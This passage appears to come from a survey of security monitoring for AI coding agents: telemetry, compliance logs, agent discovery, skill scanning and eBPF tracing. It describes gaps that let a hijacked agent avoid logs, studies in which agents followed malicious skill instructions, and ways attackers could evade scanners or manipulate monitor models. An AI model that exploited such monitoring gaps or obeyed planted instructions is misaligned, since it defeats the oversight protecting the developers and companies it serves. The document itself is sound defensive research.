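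Claude Code records whether an action was approved by the user, a hook or "config". "Config" covers company policy, the developer's own rules, the permission mode and tools that Claude Code classes as safe, and the recorded event does not specify which of these applied. If a developer once clicked "don't ask again", every later command that matches the saved rule is also recorded as "config", so an analyst could easily mistake the developer's earlier choice for company policy.

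Claude Code also logs changes of permission mode, which would reveal a developer switching to permission-bypass mode during a session. A session that starts in that mode may not produce such an event, because the mode has not changed.

Administrators can configure telemetry for every developer. Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code has removed developers' settings that would send the data to a different destination. Developers can still switch off a type of record unless the administrator has locked that choice too. These locks apply only to Claude Code, so they do not stop a developer, or a hijacked agent, from starting another agent program that sends no telemetry.

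By default, Claude Code sends events in batches every five seconds, so many commands will have finished before the record arrives. It also sends only raw events, so the company has to write its own detection rules and compare sessions itself.

A hook can refuse a tool call before the call runs. But it checks the call as the agent program presents it, so a hook that checks an installation command does not automatically check the scripts that the package runs. Hooks can also fail, and Claude Code's telemetry includes a count of hooks that failed without blocking anything. A security team that relies on hooks should watch that count.

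At the start of each session, Claude Code can report every configured hook and whether it comes from the user's, the project's or the company's settings. This would help expose malware such as Shai-Hulud that adds its own hooks. The event does not include the command the hook runs, so an analyst would still need the settings file or the EDR record to see it.

### Codex's telemetry

Codex uses the same standard. Its export is also off by default and omits the text of prompts unless the company chooses to include it, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The document lists events for prompts, approval decisions, tool results, the use of MCP servers, and connections that the network proxy allowed or refused. The connection events are particularly useful because they put the agent's request and the proxy's decision in one log.

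Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's files, so a hostile project cannot redirect these records. The user's own configuration file can still change those settings. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) distinguishes company requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can override for a session. OpenAI's published example puts telemetry in the ordinary configuration file rather than in the requirements, so a company that copies it should check whether its developers can turn the logs off.

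Coverage may also depend on how Codex starts. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that in April 2026, Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as an MCP server for another program. A company could therefore have complete logs for developers who type requests into Codex and none for an automated system that uses Codex as a tool.

When an endpoint alert involves Codex, OpenAI's security team uses a triage agent to read these logs. The triage agent examines the original request, the approvals, the tool results and any network block, and people then review its analysis. The aim is to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation. OpenAI does not report how often the triage agent is wrong.

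### Anthropic's Compliance API

In August 2026, Anthropic began providing transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions through its Compliance API, which a company's software can use to retrieve records. Each transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's responses, and the tool calls and results that Anthropic lists for that conversation. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each session also comes with a verified user ID and email address, message identifiers and timestamps.

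A company's software can retrieve the transcripts by querying Anthropic's servers, so the company no longer has to collect session files from each laptop before Claude Code deletes them, which it does after 30 days by default. Anthropic intends the transcripts mainly for legal discovery and data loss prevention. The software cannot use these queries to hold a command until someone has read the request.

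The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) notes that the interface does not cover local hooks, local configuration or activity with other companies' models. If a malicious hook started a program whenever a session opened, EDR would record the program, but the transcript might contain only an ordinary conversation about a failing test. If a developer switched from Claude Code to Codex, Anthropic's transcripts would no longer cover their work, though OpenAI's *Governance* describes a separate export of Codex activity logs.

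Which records can be collected depends as much on the account as on the program. Anthropic counts a local session only if the user was signed in with the organisation's account. The beta also excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Anthropic's developer platform or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's separate *Claude Platform Compliance API* logs administrative events, such as logins, but not conversations with the model. Telemetry is also less complete for many of these sessions, because when Claude Code uses an API key or another company's cloud, its events lack the developer's name and email address unless the organisation adds them.

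Anthropic cuts the recorded input of each tool call to 10,000 bytes by default, although a company can ask for about a megabyte. The default record of a long script could therefore omit a harmful line near the end.

The Hacker News article promotes Token Security, which sells tools for governing agents. It cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals that the company commissioned. In the survey, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, yet 82% had discovered an agent in the past year that security, IT or governance staff had not known about. Token Security benefits from that contrast, but the figures suggest that a team can be satisfied with its logs because it does not know which agents are missing from them.

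### Microsoft's launch

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls for what it calls the "agentic insider", an agent that already has access to a company's systems and may misuse it. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's tools could by then find 60 types of local agent on employees' machines, 35 of them newly added. The list includes Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. In May, Microsoft (2026) was starting with a single agent, OpenClaw, and promised to add Claude Code and others soon.

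The figure of 60 refers to finding agents, which is easier than recording or controlling what they do. Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview* describes an inventory of supported agents and MCP configurations. It describes runtime protection, which monitors the agent loop and blocks malicious instructions, as a separate function that a company must enable.

Runtime protection also covers fewer cases. According to Appel's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, Defender receives events through an agent's hooks where they exist and otherwise inspects traffic between the agent and the model. Inspection fails for agents that use the newer web protocol HTTP/3 or certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only particular certificates and so rejects a proxy's substitute. In June, Miller (2026), an independent analyst of Microsoft's products,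 described the protected agents as a "narrow but important range". Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* also lists protection for local agents on Windows as a public preview.

The October launch adds a risk score for each agent, based on signals from Microsoft's identity, endpoint, cloud and network tools. As the score rises, the agent might first lose the ability to change anything, then need a person's approval for its most consequential actions, and finally be isolated or stopped. A change in the score also triggers an investigation by Guardian Agents, Microsoft's own security agents, which can recommend or apply containment. People still set the policies and approval rules.

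Gradual restrictions make sense when the evidence is ambiguous, because wrongly removing an agent's write access is less disruptive than stopping it in the middle of a task. The approval step is less reassuring, because the testers in Anthropic's study readily approved dangerous commands.

Microsoft says the score rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. Analysts have found this hard to judge from endpoint records, and Riley's report gives no error rate for it. Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft Security, wrote that future controls should explain why an agent acts, so Microsoft regards that part as unfinished. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) lists the new features under Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception, so a company that only uses Defender may not have them.

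### SentinelOne's claim

SentinelOne, another maker of endpoint software, makes a broader claim about existing products. Its chief product officer, Chris Corde, argued in an interview that agents' activity takes place inside agent platforms and that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*).

The claim is right about the conversation with the model, and an ordinary sensor may log a call to a remote MCP server only as a connection. But the claim is wrong about much of what the agent does afterwards. Sophos' ordinary rules fired when agents decrypted browser passwords, and Elastic reconstructed four days of activity on a Mac from endpoint records.

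SentinelOne announced Singularity Agentic Detection and Response, which links a prompt to the actions that follow it, a week before the interview. The product combines SentinelOne's EDR with technology from Prompt Security, a company it acquired. SentinelOne therefore has a commercial reason to describe older products, including its competitors', as blind. Linking prompts to actions is still a sensible response to the gap, and OpenAI takes much the same approach with its own logs.

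Corde also criticises products that monitor agents from a network gateway, because a gateway cannot record or block what an agent does to local files. This criticism is fair when the gateway is the only control. However, a gateway that decrypts traffic receives more than Corde implies, because Codex sends its earlier tool calls and their results each time it calls the model. The gateway still has no independent record of whether those results are accurate or what else the commands did.

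### The developer and the agent share an account

Claude Code acts under the account of the developer who started the session, not a separate service account. Its telemetry and the operating system both attribute every command and file edit to that developer. This helps an investigator identify whose session it was, but the investigator also needs to know whether the developer or the agent chose the action.

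On the laptop, the process tree often shows which commands the agent ran, because they appear beneath the agent program. This connection can be lost when the agent sets something to run later, as with the background jobs on the Mac that Elastic investigated. The sensor would then have to connect each job to the earlier session through the file that defined it.

Remote services usually have even less information for distinguishing an agent from the developer. If an agent uses the developer's token, the service's log attributes the request to the developer.

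### Connecting a request to its effects

Within Claude Code's telemetry, an analyst can easily trace a suspicious command back to the user prompt that led to it. Each prompt has an identifier that also appears on the resulting tool calls and permission decisions. Each tool call has its own identifier, which hooks also receive.

EDR records use different identifiers, such as the operating system's process numbers. Anthropic does not list a process number or computer name among the standard details attached to Claude Code's events, although a company can add its own labels. Without such labels, analysts have to match the two logs by user, time and command text. That works for an unusual command, but two agents running the same test suite under one account in the same minute would be hard to tell apart.

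Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta and off by default, is a partial solution. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier to each shell command in an environment variable, a named value that a program normally passes to the programs it starts. A program designed to read the identifier can attach its own records to the same trace. This would help with endpoint alerts only if the EDR sensor also recorded the variable. Malicious code could remove or replace the variable before starting another program.

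Security teams can also match telemetry to Claude Code's saved session files, but Anthropic warns that the files' format is internal and that any new release may break the matching. A team would have to test the matching after updates, or it might not discover a failure until an investigation.

### Secrets, private work and volume

The settings that make these logs useful also cause them to record sensitive data. A command line may contain a password, as one did on the Mac that Elastic investigated, and a tool result may contain customer records or unreleased code. Developers also type things into an agent that they would not expect a security analyst to read. Anthropic advises companies to filter or redact sensitive values in their log system, but automatic filters can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format.

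Redacting all the text protects developers but makes investigations harder, because analysts often need the request to tell whether an action was harmless. A company could instead store the text separately and let analysts open a session only when an alert refers to it. This would limit casual reading, but the stored text would still be valuable to an intruder, and an automatic monitor that compares every action with its request would still need access to all of it.

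The amount of data depends heavily on which records the company keeps. Claude Code can log every complete request to the model, and each request includes the conversation so far. If a session makes 200 model calls, each of which adds 5 kilobytes to the conversation, and the agent never shortens it, the final transcript is 1 megabyte. The logged requests add up to 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) kilobytes, or about 100 megabytes. For 500 such sessions a day, the company would store about 50 gigabytes of requests, compared with half a gigabyte if it kept only the final transcripts.

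Claude Code limits this by cutting each logged request to about 60 kilobytes unless the company stores complete copies in files. In the example, the conversation passes that limit after 12 calls, so the logged requests would be incomplete for most of the session. Logging prompts and tool calls as separate events avoids the repetition but leaves out most of what the agent read.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

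Giving agents their own identities would solve part of the attribution problem. Microsoft is extending Entra Agent ID, part of its system for managing logins, to the local agents that its tools discover, including ones it does not recognise. A service that accepted such an identity could record that an agent acted for a particular developer and give the agent narrower permissions than the developer's.

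Microsoft also plans to make those permissions temporary through a feature it calls Dynamic Permissions. An agent will receive only the permissions a task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for. As with any least-privilege system, somebody has to work out what each task needs. An agent with too few permissions will keep stopping to ask for more, and if it has too many, its separate identity adds little protection.

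Each service that the agent uses must also support the new identity. Until they all do, the developer's tokens remain on the laptop, where an agent running under the developer's account can find and use them. The service would then still log the action as the developer's. Running the agent under its own operating-system account would help keep the tokens out of reach, but OpenAI needed administrator rights to set up even a limited version of this for Codex on Windows. Companies would also have to assign an owner to each agent identity and remove unused ones.

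Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, although an automated attacker could have used them before they expired. A short lifetime does not limit a token's permissions, which were too broad on the token that PocketOS's agent found.

Expiry also interrupts long tasks unless something renews the credential. If the agent can renew it without the developer, malicious code running under the same account may be able to do so too. If the developer has to approve each renewal, they face another prompt, which they may accept without reading.

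## Tests of tools that find agents and recognise malicious instructions

Detailed logs and separate identities help only with agents a company knows about. A developer can install another agent in minutes, or write one in a few dozen lines of Python, without leaving a trace in those records. A known agent can also pick up malicious instructions that nobody has checked. Researchers have built tools for both problems, and tools that trace an event on a computer back to the model's instructions. Most of the tests took place on laboratory machines.

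### Finding agents that nobody registered

Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, studied nearly 10,000 developer environments. It reported in June 2026 that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% used two or more AI coding environments. Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis cite these figures in *Detecting Shadow AI*, along with Snyk's August estimate that security teams know about roughly a third of their organisation's AI tools. Snyk based the estimate on customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought it because they suspected a problem. The June figures count installed software, some of which employers had presumably approved.

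Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved tools could multiply by themselves, because agents write scripts, set up MCP servers and sometimes create other agents. In their model, a company retires a share δ of its unapproved tools each month, while a share φ of the tools each create σ new ones. The total grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. For example, if a tenth of the tools each created one new tool a month, the company would have to retire at least a tenth of its tools every month to prevent exponential growth. Nobody has measured σ, so the model doesn't show whether any company meets the condition for exponential growth.

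The paper sorts agents and related software into nine classes: command-line agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, editor extensions, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, agent frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers. It lists six places to look for evidence of them: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history. On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six. A home-made agent that behaved much the same way left evidence in only two, its network connections (one to a model provider) and its running processes (a shell).

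A web proxy can reveal an agent's connection to a model provider, but it misses agents whose model runs on the laptop, because their requests to the model never reach the company network. If an agent uses a relay, a server that passes requests to a provider under a different domain name, the proxy logs the relay's name instead of the provider's. Even when an agent connects directly, the proxy does not normally record which program on the laptop opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script can look the same.

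Software on the laptop can identify the program, but the program's behaviour may still be ambiguous. One script might contact a model provider and run commands, while another contacts a package registry and runs the same commands. Canale and Soulis call these behavioural twins. A rule based only on the process tree and whether there is a connection has to flag both or neither.

Their open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which service a program connects to. It scans the computer once an hour and compares what it finds with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. Its main rule for unfamiliar agents looks for a process that is connected to a model and has started a shell, directly or through another process. When it finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but does not block anything.

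Canale and Soulis tested the program on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted real AI services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. They checked for false alarms with nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins and five ordinary development tasks. They repeated each test five times and used the majority result.

| Detection method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
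|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates Agent Detector's accuracy, as its developers acknowledge. Earlier versions raised a false alarm and missed four agents in the same tests, and the developers corrected the program before the final runs. It also found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. It raised no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads, but with so few workloads, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in three.

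Timing is a bigger problem in real use. In the tests, Agent Detector scanned within seconds of each agent starting. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program identifies them from Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. In a separate experiment, these entries expired within five minutes while the agents stayed connected, so an hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Connections to Anthropic are easier to identify because the company publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API.

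Agents that connect only some of the time are also easy to miss. Agent Detector found one of these in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside WSL and one with a relay's address written into its code. It found an agent whose relay appeared in a setting, and another that used a local model on a familiar port. An EDR sensor would be more likely to catch brief activity because it records continuously, but it would still have to recognise the service as an AI model.

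Finding an agent also does not show whether anyone wanted what it did. When Canale and Soulis scanned the laptop with administrator rights, Agent Detector reported background services from Claude Desktop and the Codex application as active, but these services run even when nobody is using the applications.

### Agents that followed malicious skills

An approved agent becomes risky if its user installs a malicious skill. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested how two agents respond to such skills. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack tests, and used six language models to help turn them into 2,826 malicious skills. The agents were Gemini CLI, running the model gemini-3-flash, and Qwen Code, running qwen3-coder-plus. In each test, an agent had two minutes to build a simple web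 application in a project containing one of the skills, and every action was approved automatically.

Across 5,629 completed runs, the agents explicitly recognised the threat in only 112, or 1.99%. Gemini CLI intended to follow the malicious instruction in about 96% of its runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%, depending on how the researchers scored unclear cases. In most of the 843 runs where the attack failed, the agent had not recognised the threat. It never mentioned the instruction in 421 runs, mentioned it without acting on it in 236, and dismissed it as irrelevant to the task in 74. An agent that overlooks an instruction is not a dependable safeguard, because it may notice and follow the next one.

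The skills covered eleven ATT&CK categories. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent intended to comply.

| Purpose of the malicious command | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into a system) | 95.2% | 87.2% |
| Defence evasion | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) | 95.5% | 77.7% |
| Discovery | 97.1% | 75.9% |
| Credential access | 97.1% | 70.1% |
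| Execution | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 97.9% | 60.4% |
| Persistence | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| Impact (disrupting or destroying data) | 87.9% | 56.2% |
| Command and control | 97.4% | 49.1% |
| Exfiltration | 95.5% | 38.5% |

Qwen Code was more cautious about commands that contacted outside servers or destroyed data than about commands that looked like routine administration. Some of these percentages are based on few runs, with only 96 for persistence and 131 for exfiltration across both agents.

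All of these rates measure what agents said rather than the damage they did. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's output stated that it would run the harmful command or had already run it. A separate check confirmed only one case in which the command had run. The researchers attributed this to the two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox, which usually stopped the agent before the command finished. That is plausible, but the study cannot show how many commands would have finished on a developer's laptop.

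Intent was also hard to judge. Three language models voted on whether each transcript showed intent to comply. For Qwen Code, one model classified 22% of runs as showing it and another classified 95%. One of the researchers then labelled 240 transcripts without seeing the votes, mostly ones on which the models had disagreed. This gave an estimate of 71% for Qwen Code, close to the majority vote, so the overall rate is more reliable than any single model's verdicts.

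The study covers one development task and two agents, and does not include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Other models may be much more resistant, as the Claude models were in Trajectory Labs' tests of prompt injection. Installing a skill also gives its instructions more apparent authority than text on a web page has, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Checking skills before installation

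A company can check a skill before any agent reads it. In *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the same team presents a program that first searches the skill's text for 530 patterns associated with attacks. If it finds none, it allows the skill. Otherwise, it sends the passages around the matches to a language model, which rates the skill as safe, suspicious or malicious. SkillGate then allows the skill, warns the user, quarantines the skill or blocks it, depending on the rating and the model's confidence.

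The researchers tested SkillGate on 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones made by hand. They also tested ClawVet, which uses fixed patterns, and Cisco's SkillScanner, which can work with or without a language model.

| Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| SkillGate's pattern search alone | 90.0% | 27.1% |
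| The same language model reading every skill | 80.4% | 1.76% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| SkillScanner, fixed rules, medium severity or above | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 18.0% | 0.73% |

The language model removed nearly all of the pattern search's false alarms, but also cleared about 20 malicious skills that the search had caught. SkillGate raised an average of 17 false alarms, mostly over encoded text in code examples and documentation. It used 77% fewer tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than a system that sent every skill to the model in full. The check took about 0.8 seconds on average, a short delay for something a developer does only occasionally. It took 0.14 seconds when no pattern matched and 2.2 seconds when the model was used.

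The share of SkillGate's warnings that would be correct in practice depends on how common malicious skills are, and so on where a company gets its skills. Malicious skills made up 9.1% of the test set, and 87.5% of the skills SkillGate flagged were malicious. The team's risk assessment cites a survey of 98,380 public skills in which only 157, or 0.16%, were confirmed as malicious. At that level, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one warning in ten would be correct. In a registry where 20% of skills were malicious, as researchers reportedly found in one case, about 94% of warnings would be correct.

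The results also depend on attackers not having studied SkillGate's published rules. Fifteen of the 150 malicious skills matched no pattern, so the language model never checked them. An attacker who tested a skill against the rules before releasing it could probably evade them more often. Other research covers part of this gap. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes malicious skills found in real use and verifies that its samples work, while *SkillSentry* (2026) also uses samples altered to evade detection. Fixed sets of samples are less suited to simulating an attacker who can keep revising a skill against a particular company's scanner.

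### Joining model traffic to system events

Because agent logs and EDR records are hard to match, some researchers have built systems that record both the model traffic and its effects. *AgentSight* does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.

AgentSight attaches a probe to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic. The probe copies the requests the agent sends to the model, and the model's replies, in unencrypted form. Other probes record when the agent or its descendant processes start programs, open files and make network connections. AgentSight then compares the two records by checking whether the program responsible for an event belongs to the agent's process tree, whether the event followed a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether it involved a filename, web address or command from that reply. A second language model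 reads the combined record and assesses whether the actions fit the task.

In the paper's security test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its goal. The test demonstrates the method well but covers only one attack. The paper does not report how the model judged comparable harmless sessions, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The model may also be open to manipulation, because the record it reads can include the attacker's text.

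AgentSight can fail to link an exchange with the model to its effect if the effect comes much later or from an unrelated program. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each exchange, and the label spreads to the processes, files and network connections the exchange leads to. If an unrelated program later opens a labelled file, that program receives the label too.

In one test by Bao and colleagues, an agent scheduled a job that opened a remote-control connection an hour later. The operating system's scheduler started the job, so the process tree did not lead back to the agent, but the label did. In the other test, one session planted a malicious instruction in a project file and a later session followed it. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both connections, but they did not run it on these cases.

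Labels can also spread until they connect events that have little to do with each other. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent request and linking it to the old one. Its developers have not measured how often it makes false connections or misses real ones.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way but does not read the model traffic, which keeps prompts private. An analyst could therefore trace a file to an agent session but would need another log to find the request that led to it.

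| System | What it connects | Added time or load | Detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model traffic and events in the agent's process tree | 0.4–4.9% | One prompt injection attack |
| AgentLoupe | Model traffic and effects, including delayed ones | 4.5–8.0% | Two staged attacks |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | 0.2–3.5% | One staged chain of events |

The measurements come from different computers and tasks, so they are not a precise ranking of the systems. When Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on their own machine, it caused a slowdown of 1.7% to 4.5%, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for AgentLoupe. Most developers would probably accept a slowdown of this size. A more serious limitation is that all three teams tested on Linux, while many developers use Macs or Windows computers.

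### Monitoring agents at Uber

*ADR* describes Uber's own monitoring system, which the company had run on employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. By then it covered over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Every hour, a program on each laptop reads the sessions that agents have saved. One language model screens the sessions and passes doubtful ones to another, which can inspect a tool's source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks.

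Uber first tested ADR on 302 tasks based partly on the company's own work. ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. On AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, ADR caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. Its detection rate was 67% on the first test and 100% on AgentDojo, which shows how much detection rates depend on the attacks used.

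In daily use, analysts classed 49% of the alerts they reviewed as false positives, many from sessions involving large codebases. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The remaining 34% were genuine problems.

These figures are compatible with the perfect score on harmless tasks. Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.4%, which would produce about 140 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. Attacks are also far rarer in ordinary work than in the test, where they made up 14% of the tasks.

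Most of the genuine problems were exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds that employees had accidentally shared outside the company's network, but it often found them too late to prevent the exposure. Uber therefore added a hook that checks prompts for credentials before Cursor or Claude Code sends them. Of the 212 credentials the hook flagged, 206 were real. The hook uses simple text checks, which work well because many credentials have recognisable formats. Uber found that such checks fail when an attack can be recognised only from context or from what a tool does.

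Uber's staff also tested ADR with staged attacks, and it detected one in which a deceptive prompt led an agent to run outside code. But the production figures do not show how many real attacks ADR missed, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it had flagged. To estimate that number, Uber would have to review a random sample of the sessions ADR did not flag, and the sample would need to be very large if attacks are as rare as the company reports.
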